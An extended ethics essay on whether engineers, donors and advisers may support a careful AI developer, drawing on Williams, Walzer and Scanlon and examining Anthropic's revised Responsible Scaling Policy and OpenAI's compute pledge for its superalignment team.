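An engineer might accept the whole harm-reduction argument and still turn down the job. She agrees that the careful company is less dangerous than its rivals, and that her work there would probably make everyone slightly safer. But she thinks nobody should be building superintelligence, and she doesn't want to be one of the people who do. Some of her friends will admire this, while others will ask why keeping her hands clean should matter more than other people's lives.

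### George and the weapons laboratory

The philosopher Bernard Williams defended this kind of refusal in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973). In his example, George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The older man isn't keen on them either, but the laboratory will carry on regardless, and if George refuses, the job will go to someone who would push the research along faster. George's wife sees nothing particularly wrong with the work.

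Utilitarians, who think we should always do whatever has the best results, would tell George to take the job. Williams thought this was the wrong answer, and objected most to how they reach it. George's opposition to these weapons is one of the commitments his life is about, not a taste he can trade for something else he likes. Utilitarians ask him to set it aside because a stranger's zeal happens to have changed which choice has the best results. Williams called this an attack on George's integrity, by which he meant acting from the convictions that are most deeply one's own.

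Williams also denied that we are as responsible for what we fail to prevent as for what we do. In his other example, a traveller called Jim reaches a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one, but if Jim refuses, a soldier named Pedro will shoot them all. Williams argued that Jim would not make those deaths happen by refusing, because Pedro would still choose to kill. Yet he supposed that Jim should probably shoot, so he did not think that a personal objection always determines what someone should do.

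George's story is a good reason to doubt that "someone worse will do it" settles what a person should do. It does not show that a chemist without George's convictions would be wrong to take the job, or that a deep commitment is a good one. Someone who has spent ten years trying to build superintelligence as fast as possible would also lose something central to his life by stopping, and the rest of us might still want him to stop. Williams doesn't say how much harm George's rival would do. If George's slower work would prevent an attack that kills 10,000 people, his choice starts to look like Jim's.

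### How a safety researcher differs from George

A worried recruit at an AI company is told much the same thing as George, that the company will carry on without her and the next candidate cares less. But George's job would go against his convictions, while some recruits would be acting on theirs. Joe Carlsmith had spent years on the risks of advanced AI before he joined Anthropic, so a job shaping Claude's character could continue that commitment. Someone who thinks nobody should train frontier models has a stronger reason, based on integrity, to refuse an offer to help train one.

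George would also do good mainly by being less productive than his rival, while a safety researcher can do good by doing her job well. But most AI engineers are less desperate for work than George, so they have less excuse for taking a job they believe is wrong.

Williams assumed that his characters could be practically certain of what would happen if they refused, and added that the more horrible an act is, the more certain its benefits need to be. Nobody at an AI company has that certainty. The engineer might speed up the race enough to cancel the good she does, and if she can't tell which effect is larger, nobody can fairly accuse her of letting people die by staying away. The captives also beg Jim to accept the captain's offer, which is a large part of why shooting one of them seems right. Nobody has asked the eight billion people AI endangers, and many of them would probably beg the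 engineer not to join.

So she may refuse. She must refuse if her help fails the conditions for a lesser-evil justification, and most of us think a few jobs are so terrible that people must refuse them even if their replacement would be worse. According to BioEdge, a bioethics news site, Peter Singer has written that strict utilitarians would have to accept that at least some guards at Auschwitz were not acting wrongly. Singer was describing an implication of the theory, but many people would take it as a reason to reject the theory. In 2015 a German court sentenced a 94-year-old former camp bookkeeper to four years in prison, although somebody else would surely have done the job.

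The comparison shows that taking a job isn't permissible merely because someone worse would otherwise take it. But AI developers are not trying to kill anyone, and their work may save lives, so it doesn't follow that everyone must refuse to work for them.

### The charge of self-indulgence

Many people would call Jim squeamish if he refused. Nineteen people who could have lived would die, and their relatives could truthfully tell him that he could have prevented it. Williams observed that the captives have no interest in Jim's integrity.

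Williams replied that the word "squeamish" adds nothing to the argument. George is reluctant because he believes the work is wrong. He may be mistaken, but his critics have to show that he is. People who call him squeamish treat his reluctance as an unpleasant feeling, like a fear of needles, that he should put up with for the sake of others.

Williams returned to the charge in a later essay, *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence* (1981), where he argued that the fault of self-indulgent people is that they care more about their own goodness than about what it is supposed to be for. A self-indulgent man helping a friend thinks about how generous he is being, rather than what his friend needs. Similarly, a lover might act out of love for his image as a great Tristan rather than out of love for Isolde.

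Utilitarians can have this fault too. Williams imagined one who likes to see himself as a servant of the general welfare, and for that reason abandons someone who depends on him. An AI safety researcher could join a company for a similar reason, if she enjoys seeing herself as a realist who makes hard choices while purists protest from outside.

People who refuse to take part in something sometimes say that if others are going to do evil, at least it won't be "through me". Williams thought these words didn't reveal their motive. Someone who refuses to work on weapons might fear contamination, or might care about the people the weapons would kill. Williams took a large personal sacrifice as some evidence, though not proof, that a refusal isn't self-indulgent. An engineer who gives up $4 million in shares and spends five years campaigning for a treaty is easier to believe than one who turns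 down a job she didn't want and often talks about it.

This is a good defense of George's character, but a person can refuse from the best of motives and still make the wrong choice, as Jim probably would if he refused.

Aid organisations have had a similar dispute. In *Weight(s) of complicity*, London (2019) responds to an article by Buth and colleagues, who argued that worries about complicity often stifle ethical debate and encourage "moral narcissism", which means caring more about seeming good than about the people who need help. Médecins Sans Frontières faced the problem in Myanmar in 2014, when the government told it to leave Rakhine state, where the Rohingya minority was being persecuted. Some people in the charity thought it had to speak out whatever the consequences. But the government might then have expelled it from the whole country. It was treating up to 35,000 people there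 for HIV, nobody else could take over, and it decided to stay.

London replied that neglecting complicity can produce a different kind of moral narcissism. An organisation could be so sure of its good intentions that it assumes its presence is helping, and an AI company with a mission to save the world could easily make the same mistake. London also pointed out that complicity can damage an organisation's integrity and the public's trust in it, as well as harm other people. London doubted that there was one best way to weigh these risks, and suggested that organisations with different priorities might do more good together than if they all followed the same rule.

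AI safety could also benefit from having people both inside and outside the companies. Employees learn things that outsiders can't, but they won't say everything that outsiders can. However, a researcher who speeds up the AI race gives campaigners less time to stop it, whereas a charity that stays in a country doesn't usually undo the work of one that leaves.

### Protest that changes nothing

Sometimes refusing a job has no effect, because the company quickly hires someone else and nobody outside it hears about the refusal. Hill (1991), in *Symbolic protest and calculated silence*, asks whether it is worth denouncing an injustice when there is no reasonable hope of stopping it or changing anyone's mind. Some people say that one cannot stand silently by, while others see such a protest as an empty gesture by someone who wants to feel pure.

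Protest can still have a point, because it dissociates the protester from the wrong. Imagine that a golf club votes to exclude Jews, and one member who voted against the rule knows he will never overturn it. If he keeps paying dues and having lunch there, both the other members and the people the club excludes can reasonably conclude that he accepts the rule. He can truthfully tell them that he doesn't by resigning.

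He can only do this because he belongs to the club. Someone with no ties to Anthropic has little to dissociate from, while an early donor has more, as does a researcher whose reputation has helped the company recruit. Employees may also have a duty to speak. *Silence as complicity and action as silence* (2024) argues that silence sometimes amounts to complicity, for instance when many people in an organisation know about negligence and say nothing.

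But the wish to dissociate oneself is a fairly weak reason. It can justify leaving a golf club or declining a job that someone equally good will take, though it would not justify letting the captives in Jim's case die.

### The politician with dirty hands

Even if Jim is right to shoot, we would be disturbed if he went back to looking at plants as though nothing had happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* describes the related idea that doing the right thing in politics must sometimes conflict with profound moral norms.

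*Political Action* (Walzer, 1973) gives two examples. In one, a decent candidate can win an important election only by promising school building contracts to a dishonest local party boss. In the other, a politician who promised peace takes office during a colonial war. Rebels have hidden bombs in apartment buildings, set to go off within 24 hours, and a captured rebel leader probably knows where they are. The politician believes that torture is always wrong, but orders it to save the people in the buildings.

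Walzer thought that both men could be doing the right thing and still be guilty. We want the candidate to make the deal, but we also want him to hate making it. Walzer wrote of the politician who orders torture that "it is by his dirty hands that we know him". An immoral politician would pretend his hands were clean, and a man who cared only about his own morality would never have given the order.

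This sounds like a contradiction, and utilitarians would say it is one. They think that if the order was right, the politician overcame an inhibition and committed no crime. A justified act can't also be wrong all things considered, but a person can be justified and still wrong somebody. If you promised a friend a lift to the airport, and she misses her flight because you stopped to take an injured cyclist to hospital, you did the right thing, but you still owe her an apology and perhaps the fare.

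Philosophers call what remains after a moral conflict "moral residue". Tillyris's *Dirty Hands and Suffering* quotes Stephen de Wijze, who denied that guilt in such cases is just "a vestige of primitive moral sensibility". On this view, even the right choice can leave something unresolved, unlike the right answer to a mathematical puzzle. That seems correct, though how much a person should feel depends on what they did. For example, guilt over a missed flight would be excessive, but a politician who felt only regret about torture would be frightening.

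Supporters of an AI developer lack one justification that Walzer's politician has. He acts for citizens who chose him and expect him to protect them, whereas nobody elected Anthropic's investors. Walzer thought that ordinary people probably have a right to avoid positions in which they might have to do terrible things. He was less sympathetic to a candidate who runs for office and then won't do what it takes to win. By the same reasoning, an engineer may decline a job deciding when to release dangerous models, but if she accepts it, she can't leave the unpleasant decisions to her colleagues.

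Because of moral residue, a supporter whose help is justified should still acknowledge that they are helping to endanger people who never agreed to it, and that those people are entitled to object. Carlsmith came close to acknowledging this when he wrote that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk.

They should also be candid with the public. In *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, the podcaster Liron Shapira suggested that anyone who joins Anthropic should at least be able to put a note on their profile saying that somebody should stop the company.

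Nobody can repair an extinction, but a supporter can give away the profits, press for laws that would end the AI race, and help the victims of smaller disasters, such as patients at a hospital that a criminal hacked using the company's model.

Walzer thought that a willingness to acknowledge and bear guilt was the only evidence of goodness such a politician could offer. But it is easy to express guilt, and a supporter who expresses deep unease every year while collecting the same salary and changing nothing gives us little reason to believe them.

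### Holly Elmore's break with effective altruists

Holly Elmore thinks Carlsmith's unease was of this kind. Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns for an international treaty to pause frontier AI development. When Carlsmith announced that he was joining Anthropic, she called him a sellout. She told Shapira that he had given every reason in his essay not to take the job and then took it anyway, and that she couldn't stand seeing people congratulate him.

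Elmore came to AI safety through effective altruism. She says that when she asked early on why nobody was warning the public, people told her it would make the movement look weird. She came to believe that the movement trusted technical solutions too much and elected governments too little, and that Anthropic had in effect taken it over. She eventually broke with the movement, telling effective altruists that she would no longer defer to their positions or connections, or go to parties where she had to be nice to people who had betrayed humanity. She also said she would not be friends with anyone who worked at an AI lab, though employees could contact her if they wanted to expose something or needed help leaving.

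The argument she hears most often from insiders is "I had to because of the counterfactual". She calls this the "Anthropic defense", by analogy with the Nazi plea of just following orders. She objects that people who use it can imagine whatever alternative suits them. This is a serious weakness in arguments from harm reduction, though it doesn't show that the claims are false.

Some effective altruists objected that she was attacking her own allies. One had given PauseAI $30,000, partly because of things she had written. Another cited a survey of users of the movement's online forum, in which 5 per cent wanted to accelerate AI in a safe American lab, 26 per cent wanted some kind of pause now, and 13 per cent wanted nobody ever to build human-level AI. These figures make it hard to call the whole movement an ally of the industry. But someone else pointed out that her main targets were people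 who think AI may well kill everyone and who stay friendly with the companies or work for them. The survey covered views on policy, so it can't be used to estimate how many such people there are.

Elmore says that Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writings inspired much of the AI safety movement, compared her criticism of AI company employees to executing prisoners of war. She replied that she was only using words, and that the employees were still doing what she criticized. Her argument seems stronger, because a prisoner of war has already stopped fighting and can't go home, whereas an employee can resign.

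Shapira, who supports PauseAI US, made the better objection that Elmore often guesses at people's motives. Elmore said, for example, that Carlsmith joined Anthropic because making Claude was too exciting to miss. She defended such guesses by saying that people never admit to these motives, and called giving them the benefit of the doubt "toxic charity". But Carlsmith can't disprove a claim about his hidden feelings, and arguing about them distracts from whether his work makes people safer.

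Her refusal to associate with AI company employees doesn't depend on those guesses. If she thinks their work may kill everyone, she has reason enough not to socialize with them. It is also hard to call her self-indulgent in Williams's sense, since she has moved from San Francisco to Washington to lobby elected officials.

### Who has standing to blame

Shapira then asked why Elmore had not turned on him too. He uses Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, praises it in public, and owns shares in Google in the hope of profiting before things go wrong. Elmore had criticized Zvi Mowshowitz for similar enthusiasm. She replied that Shapira's show was not built around promoting new models, but conceded that their friendship might be making her lenient. She considered investing in AI companies morally corrupting. She also said she sometimes uses AI models but never lets them write for her.

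Critics of AI companies often hear that they have no right to complain if they use the products. Philosophers would call this a dispute about standing, meaning whether a particular person is entitled to blame someone, even if the blame is deserved. If a father who smokes 40 cigarettes a day calls his son weak for smoking, the son may fairly tell him to look at himself, but the cigarettes are still dangerous. Likewise, if a critic says that a company released a model without testing it properly, the critic's subscription has no bearing on whether that is true.

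People lose the standing to blame others mainly when they excuse the same conduct in themselves. A customer with a $20 subscription would be a hypocrite for condemning other customers, but not for condemning an executive who rushed a dangerous model to market. A charity that accepts Anthropic shares can object when the company breaks a promise, but it has little standing to criticize other charities for doing the same as it did in accepting shares.

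Elmore criticised Mowshowitz more for his judgement than for hypocrisy. She compared him to a bank regulator who has an office in the bank and comes to think of its staff as colleagues. This can happen to people who spend all day with a product they love. But readers can check for it in a critic's writing, and Mowshowitz has attacked Anthropic's draft bill and questioned whether the company is good enough for the situation it faces.

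Former employees who helped build dangerous models can still criticize them, provided they accept their share of the blame. An engineer who says "we should never have released it" may persuade more people than an outsider, because she knows what happened and gains nothing by admitting her part.

People sometimes lack standing to criticize because the matter is none of their business, as when a stranger criticizes how a couple divide their housework, but this can't apply to a risk of extinction. A farmer who has never used a chatbot has as much right as anyone to object to companies that endanger his life. An Anthropic employee who condemns OpenAI for racing is in a weaker position, unless they are willing to criticize their own employer for the same thing.

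## Support on conditions, and what counts as a broken commitment

Few people who back a careful developer would back it no matter what it did. An engineer may plan to leave, or a donor to stop giving, if the company starts skipping its safety tests. Support is conditional when the supporter states terms and will withdraw the support if the developer breaks them.

Conditions limit what a supporter endorses. If you guarantee the first $10,000 of your brother's debts, you haven't vouched for the $90,000 he borrows later. Similarly, a donor who supports a developer only while it tests its models before release isn't endorsing an untested release. But a condition doesn't undo help the supporter has already given. If the developer stops testing after spending the donor's money, the money still helped to build the model.

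Conditions may also change what the developer does, if it knows about them and believes its supporters will act on them. Suppose skipping a test would earn a company $30 million, 20 engineers have said they would resign over it, and replacing each one would cost $2 million. If the executives believe all 20, they expect skipping the test to cost $40 million, which is more than it would earn, so they run the test. If they think each engineer is only 50 per cent likely to leave, the expected cost falls to $20 million and they skip it. An engineer whom the company could replace immediately at no cost has no such influence, however firmly she intends to resign.

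A private condition can keep a supporter from making excuses, even though it can't influence the developer. Someone who owns $4 million in shares will judge a broken promise more fairly if they decided beforehand what would count as one.

### What makes a condition usable

"I'll leave if the company stops being responsible" is hardly a condition at all. Companies usually change gradually, and at each step an employee can decide that this one is still responsible enough. A usable condition needs a stated trigger, a way to observe whether it has happened, and a stated response. Here are three invented examples:

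| Supporter | Trigger | How they would know | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor who gives $1 million a year | The developer releases a model before publishing its safety tests | Compare the two dates | Withhold next year's money |
| Engineer | Executives overrule the safety team's objection to a release | She attends the release meetings | Resign within a month and say why |
| Careers adviser | More than a third of the people she sent to do safety work are doing something else | Ask each of them after a year | Stop listing the company's jobs |

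A condition can fail on any of these points. Open Philanthropy's three-year review of its grant to OpenAI, for example, was due only after OpenAI had received all the money. A condition about secret research is useless to an outsider who will never hear of the research. "I'll leave if the company causes a catastrophe" has a clear trigger, but it comes too late.

Supporters can promise to stay for as long as the developer follows its own safety policy. This saves them from writing their own conditions for leaving, but the company can change those conditions by revising the policy.

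### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 19 September 2023. The policy sorted AI models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the American government's levels of precaution for handling dangerous germs. Anthropic put Claude 2, then its best model, at level 2, meaning it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but did not yet pose a real risk of catastrophe. A level 3 model might, for example, make it substantially easier for someone to kill thousands of people. Anthropic would have to protect such a model against theft before training it, and take further precautions before releasing it.

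Anthropic (2023) called the policy a "public commitment". It said in bold type that it would pause training or hold back releases if it became able to build stronger models before it could follow the safety rules for them. It added in a footnote that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make the same risk acceptable in its own. But Anthropic also said it would update the policy as it learned more, by defining higher levels and correcting the existing ones, so the commitment to pause could itself change.

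Anthropic publicly emphasised its commitment to pause. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government, said that the company was adopting the policy unilaterally and that this commitment was perhaps the policy's most notable feature. Zac Hatfield-Dodds (2023), an Anthropic employee, was delighted that the company had "formally committed" to the policy. When a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, one of the company's researchers replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic couldn't have read them.

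One outsider recalls employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound Anthropic to the mast. The phrase comes from the story of Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him up so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens, and ordered them to ignore him if he begged to be untied. Anthropic's board, however, could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels.

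### What version 3.0 changed

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low regardless of what its rivals did. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) turned the strictest safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic said that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic still promises to delay its work in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically speed up research, for instance by compressing two years of AI progress into one.

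- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies to a close race against at least one reckless rival, which is the situation that many worried supporters expect.

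Anthropic also added new requirements. It now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals on which it grades itself, though these are "not hard commitments". Every three to six months it also publishes a Risk Report on the dangers of its models. Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve any report that relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway. An outside reviewer must examine any report on a sufficiently capable model if the public version leaves a lot out. METR's criticism of Anthropic's evidence in October came in a review of one of these Risk Reports, and supporters learned things from it that they could not have learned from the old policy.

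### The reasons for the change, and the reactions

Anthropic (2026) blamed a combination of three problems. First, its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but longer laboratory studies had not shown that it was high. Second, governments had become more interested in economic growth and competition than in safety. Third, one company might be unable to meet the highest standards alone. RAND, an American research institute, had said that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

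Holden Karnofsky gave a fuller account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on its scaling policy. He is married to one of the company's founders. He wrote that a voluntary pause had never been a core goal. He had hoped the policies would push companies to work harder on safety and give lawmakers something to build on.

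Karnofsky thought this had partly worked. He believed that without something like the RSP, Anthropic would not have made Claude as hard to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. But the company's leaders thought that within two years their models might well need protection against state-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no way to provide it in time except by pausing, perhaps for years, or doing something almost as drastic. He expected that pausing alone would make Anthropic look deluded and encourage its competitors.

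He also argued that harsh consequences distort judgement. If admitting that a model is dangerous would force a pause that staff consider disastrous, they have a reason not to admit it. This is a real drawback of strict commitments, and it also applies to the conditions supporters set for themselves. An employee who has sworn to resign if the company misleads the public, for example, has a reason not to notice when it does.

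In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments", but that breaking them openly now showed more integrity than breaking them silently later. In a second post, on the details, Mowshowitz found almost no meaningful commitments left about releasing models. Anthropic promises to make a good argument for each decision, but it judges the quality of that argument itself.

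The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, similarly concluded in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that, on balance, being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments that a company won't follow in practice. GovAI also worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Honesty is certainly better than a promise Anthropic was going to break, but people who had relied on the promise wanted the company to keep it.

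Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. In April it clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate (Anthropic, 2026). Later that month it let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

Anthropic had promised to share its complete Risk Reports with all staff who have regular clearance, partly so that employees could object if the public version hid too much. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, it has to share them with only 200 of its roughly 5,300 employees, though other staff still get a version with few redactions.

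Anthropic also redefined its threshold for AI that automates research. Under the new definition, the company would not count the threshold as crossed if AI progress continued at the same pace, even if it would have been far slower without AI's help. Someone who had planned to resign when Anthropic crossed the threshold should check which definition they had in mind.

### Zac Hatfield-Dodds's conditions

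Hatfield-Dodds, who joined Anthropic in 2021, has published some of the things that would make him quit. He wrote them down before he joined, or later when a topic first came up. Some are firm rules and others depend on his judgement, and he said he would not count his pay or the donations he had pledged as a reason to stay. He would leave if:

- he thought Anthropic was, on balance, bad for the world;
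- Anthropic abolished the Long-Term Benefit Trust without a good replacement;
- there was a "severe or willful violation" of the RSP, or Anthropic misled the public about it;
- he lost trust in the integrity of its leaders.

Few employees have published anything so specific, and he deserves credit for giving outsiders something to question him about. After version 3.0 came out, one of them asked why the new version wasn't a wilful violation. If Anthropic could avoid violating the policy by rewriting it whenever it became too burdensome, the condition seemed to add nothing to his general opinion of the company.

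Hatfield-Dodds replied that "updating and violating a policy are completely different actions". He would count it as a violation if, for example, Anthropic knowingly put misleading claims in a Risk Report, hid too much from outside reviewers, or retaliated against someone who reported a breach. He also thought version 3.0 was better for safety than the old policy, and that following the old policy would not have led to good outcomes. A change he considered bad might still have made him leave under one of his other conditions.

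He is right about the word "violation". A tennis club that raises its fee from $50 to $60 hasn't violated its old rule about fees. But most of his examples are breaches of rules that version 3.0 introduced, so his condition now covers different promises from the ones Anthropic made in 2023. A supporter can avoid this problem by tying the condition to a dated text, such as "the policy as it stood on 19 September 2023". The company can still revise its policy, but the supporter then has to decide again whether to stay.

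Another participant asked about the rest of the condition. If most readers thought Anthropic had promised not to drop the commitment to pause, then either Anthropic broke that promise or it let the public misunderstand the policy. Karnofsky had already conceded that people could easily think Anthropic had committed to pause even if other developers did not, and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. The case that Anthropic misled the public is therefore stronger than the case that it violated the RSP.

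Whether that should have triggered the condition depends on how bad the misleading had to be. Someone had once asked Hatfield-Dodds whether "severe or willful" applied to misleading the public as well as to violations. If it does, sincere exaggeration by a few employees might not be enough, but if the phrase covers only violations, Karnofsky's concession comes close to establishing that the condition should have been triggered.

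### Whether a policy can be a promise

If you can release yourself from an obligation whenever you like, you don't seem to have one. Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that "he that is bound to himself only is not bound". If you resolve to give up sugar and then eat a cake, you haven't wronged anybody. On this view, Anthropic's policy was a kind of public resolution, so outsiders may be disappointed by the change but can't complain that the company broke its word.

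T. M. Scanlon's account of promising, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), explains why they might. Scanlon thinks that promises matter because people want to be assured of what others will do. Roughly, you owe it to someone to do a thing if:

1. you deliberately led them to expect that you would do it;
2. you knew that they wanted to be assured of this;
3. you acted in order to assure them, and had good reason to think you had succeeded;
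4. you both understood all of this.

You must then do it unless they release you or you have a special justification. You don't need to have used the word "promise".

An outsider who asked Anthropic's staff whether the company would really pause, and was told to hold it to its thresholds, meets this test fairly well, because they wanted assurance and the staff tried to give it. Anthropic's official statements gave the same impression, which matters because employees can't always make promises for their employer. If a bank clerk tells you that your mortgage rate will never rise, the contract still decides what you pay. A stranger who only skimmed the policy has a weaker claim, because nobody was trying to reassure that person in particular and the policy included a warning that it would change.

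Anthropic had said it would revise the policy as it learned more. That warning limited the promise without cancelling it. A babysitter who says "I'll stay until midnight, though we may have to adjust the time" can fairly leave at half past eleven, but not at eight o'clock while the parents are still out. Readers should have expected new tests and different safeguards, but many did not expect Anthropic to drop the commitment to pause.

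Karnofsky did expect large changes, since nobody had managed this kind of risk before. He also pointed out that Anthropic had said in the policy that it might abandon key commitments if other developers made no similar ones. That was a fair warning to anyone who read closely, but employees who assured people that Anthropic would pause should have passed it on.

One critic compared the change to a website promising never to share users' private messages, then amending its privacy policy and sharing them. Users who wrote messages under the old policy have the strongest complaint. Likewise, an engineer who joins Anthropic today knows what the company has promised, but one who gave up another career in 2024 because of the commitment to pause can't get those years back.

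It is unclear how many people relied on the commitment in this way. Karnofsky was surprised by how few specific examples he had seen. But one outsider described warning people that China would steal Anthropic's most powerful models, and being told that the company had committed to preventing this.

Scanlon thought that anyone who leads others to rely on them, even through carelessness, must take reasonable steps to prevent the resulting losses, for example by warning them in time. Anthropic partly did this by announcing the change before it reached the higher levels. It could also have offered to help anyone who wanted to leave because of the change.

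### Whether changed circumstances release a company

In 1902 a man named Henry rented rooms in London to watch Edward VII's coronation procession. When the king fell ill and postponed it, Henry refused to pay the rest of the rent. The court sided with him because both parties had treated the procession as the whole basis of the deal. If he had backed out because he found a better view elsewhere, he would still have owed the money.

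It is hard to argue that Anthropic's commitment depended on its rivals' cooperation in the same way. The company told the British government that it was acting unilaterally, and a race among developers was foreseeable in 2023. METR's original proposal for such policies suggested an escape clause for companies whose rivals rushed ahead, but a company that used it would have to tell its employees, board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

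Politicians did lose interest in regulating AI after 2023, and Karnofsky admitted that he had hoped for more. But he denied that a recent discovery about politics had prompted the change. He said the change was mainly meant to fix design flaws, but a badly designed promise usually still binds the person who made it. Anthropic also acknowledged in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, pausing while careless rivals raced ahead, "has not yet arisen".

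The company has a better defence if keeping the promise would hurt the people it was meant to protect. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates says you shouldn't return borrowed weapons to a friend who has since gone mad, even if he asks for them. If pausing alone would leave superintelligence to the most reckless companies, people who wanted Anthropic to pause for their own safety have good reason to release it from its promise. That would be a special justification in Scanlon's sense, but it depends on the same uncertain predictions as the harm-reduction argument.

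Even if those predictions are right, they are a better reason to break the promise when the time comes than to cancel it years ahead. Anthropic could have kept the old policy and publicly invoked an exception if it ever needed one. Karnofsky leaned against this option but said it would not obviously have been wrong.

### Four ways to weaken a commitment

When critics say that a company has broken its commitments, they may mean any of these:

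- **Violation.** The company breaks a rule that is still in force. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted several small lapses under its first RSP. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and had left some basic techniques for revealing a model's abilities out of others. It judged that the lapses posed minimal risk.
- **Announced revision.** The company changes the rule openly, as Anthropic did with version 3.0. Supporters can read the new rule and decide what to do.
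- **Quiet weakening.** The company publishes a change in a way that few people will notice. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its tests for level 4 models before it first trained a level 3 model. It dropped this promise in March 2025. The changelog inside the policy records the decision and gives a reason, but the summary on Anthropic's website mentions only a new commitment to review the thresholds.
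- **Misleading description.** The rule stays the same, but the company or its staff make it sound stricter than it is, as when employees said that a policy the board could change bound Anthropic to the mast.

What a breach is called is a poor guide to how serious it is. Finishing a test three days late is a violation, but it matters far less than openly dropping the commitment to pause, a change the MisAnthropic Statement's organisers later held against the company. Quiet weakening and misleading descriptions are especially bad for conditional supporters, who may never learn that a condition for withdrawing their support has been met.

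It can be hard to tell whether a change to a commitment breaks it. In May 2025, Anthropic decided that its level 3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who wanted to steal a model. It called this a minor revision and gave its reasons, including that so few employees could carry out such a theft. But it activated the level 3 safeguards that same month, so even if its reasons were good, we would still wonder whether it could have met the original requirement.

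### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control superintelligence. It promised to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had "secured to date" to this work over the next four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and that the team never got close to 20 per cent.

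If that is true, OpenAI's conduct looks more like a plain violation than Anthropic's does. But the pledge was vague enough to make this hard to prove. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and later grew to 1,000, it could keep its promise with 20 units, or 2 per cent of the new total, whereas many people who heard "20 per cent" probably imagined 200. The four years also run until July 2027, so OpenAI could say it still had time, even after closing the team.

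Anthropic keeps every version of its policy on its website, so anyone can compare them. OpenAI did not publish how much computing power its team received, so outsiders had to rely on leaks. A researcher who wanted to join the team because of the pledge would have done better to ask for a specific number of chips, a delivery date and permission to say publicly if the chips didn't arrive.

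## When a supporter must withdraw

Suppose a donor has promised a developer $1 million a year for five years, provided that it publishes its safety tests before it releases each model. In the third year, the developer releases a model first and publishes the tests a month later. The donor could conclude any of the following:

- They no longer have to pay the remaining $2 million.
- They have a reason not to pay it, though other reasons might outweigh that one.
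- They must not pay it.

The developer's breach of its terms frees the donor from the promise, but that freedom isn't itself a reason to stop giving. A landlord may be entitled to evict a tenant who misses a month's rent and still do better to let him stay. Most supporters were already free to stop, since customers can cancel and employees can resign.

Whether the donor has a reason to stop depends on what the breach reveals. If the tests were thorough and someone forgot to publish the results, the donor has learned little. If executives withheld the results because they were alarming, the donor has learned that the company will put a release ahead of safety, and that more money may help it do so again. The donor must then stop unless other reasons are strong enough to justify continuing.

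### The argument for a duty to withdraw

The argument that a breach can make withdrawal obligatory runs as follows:

1. Helping a developer that puts everyone's lives at risk is wrong unless the helper has a justification.
2. This supporter's justification depended on the developer keeping a commitment.
3. The developer will no longer do what it committed to.
4. The supporter has no other justification.
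5. Continuing the support would still help the developer.
6. So the supporter must stop.

Anyone who thinks the danger is negligible will reject the first premise. The second is true of only some supporters, and each can check by asking whether they would have helped if the company had never made the commitment. An engineer who would have joined anyway can't claim that the breach removed her reason for working there.

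The third premise doesn't require a strict breach. People still argue about whether Anthropic broke its word when it dropped its commitment to pause, and the answer affects whether it wronged anyone. But a supporter who was relying on the pause has lost that reason for helping, even if the company changed its policy openly and in good faith.

Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise, because a supporter can reply that the company is still the least bad. Anthropic gave a version of this reply in June 2026, arguing that a pause by one developer alone would mainly change who leads the field, and that a credible slowdown would need several developers in several countries to stop together and check on one another (Quartz, 2026).

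But a company can remain the least bad after its supporters have lost their justification. In the earlier example, investors raised a careful company's chance of leading by 2 percentage points. It was 5 points less dangerous than its rivals, so they removed 0.1 points of risk. Suppose their money also sped up the race enough to add 0.05 points. They did good on balance. Now the company drops a safeguard, and is only 2 points less dangerous than its rivals. The benefit of the same investment is:

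0.02 × 2 = 0.04 percentage points

That is less than the 0.05 points of harm, so the company's investors are now making everyone less safe, even though the company is still safer than any of its rivals.

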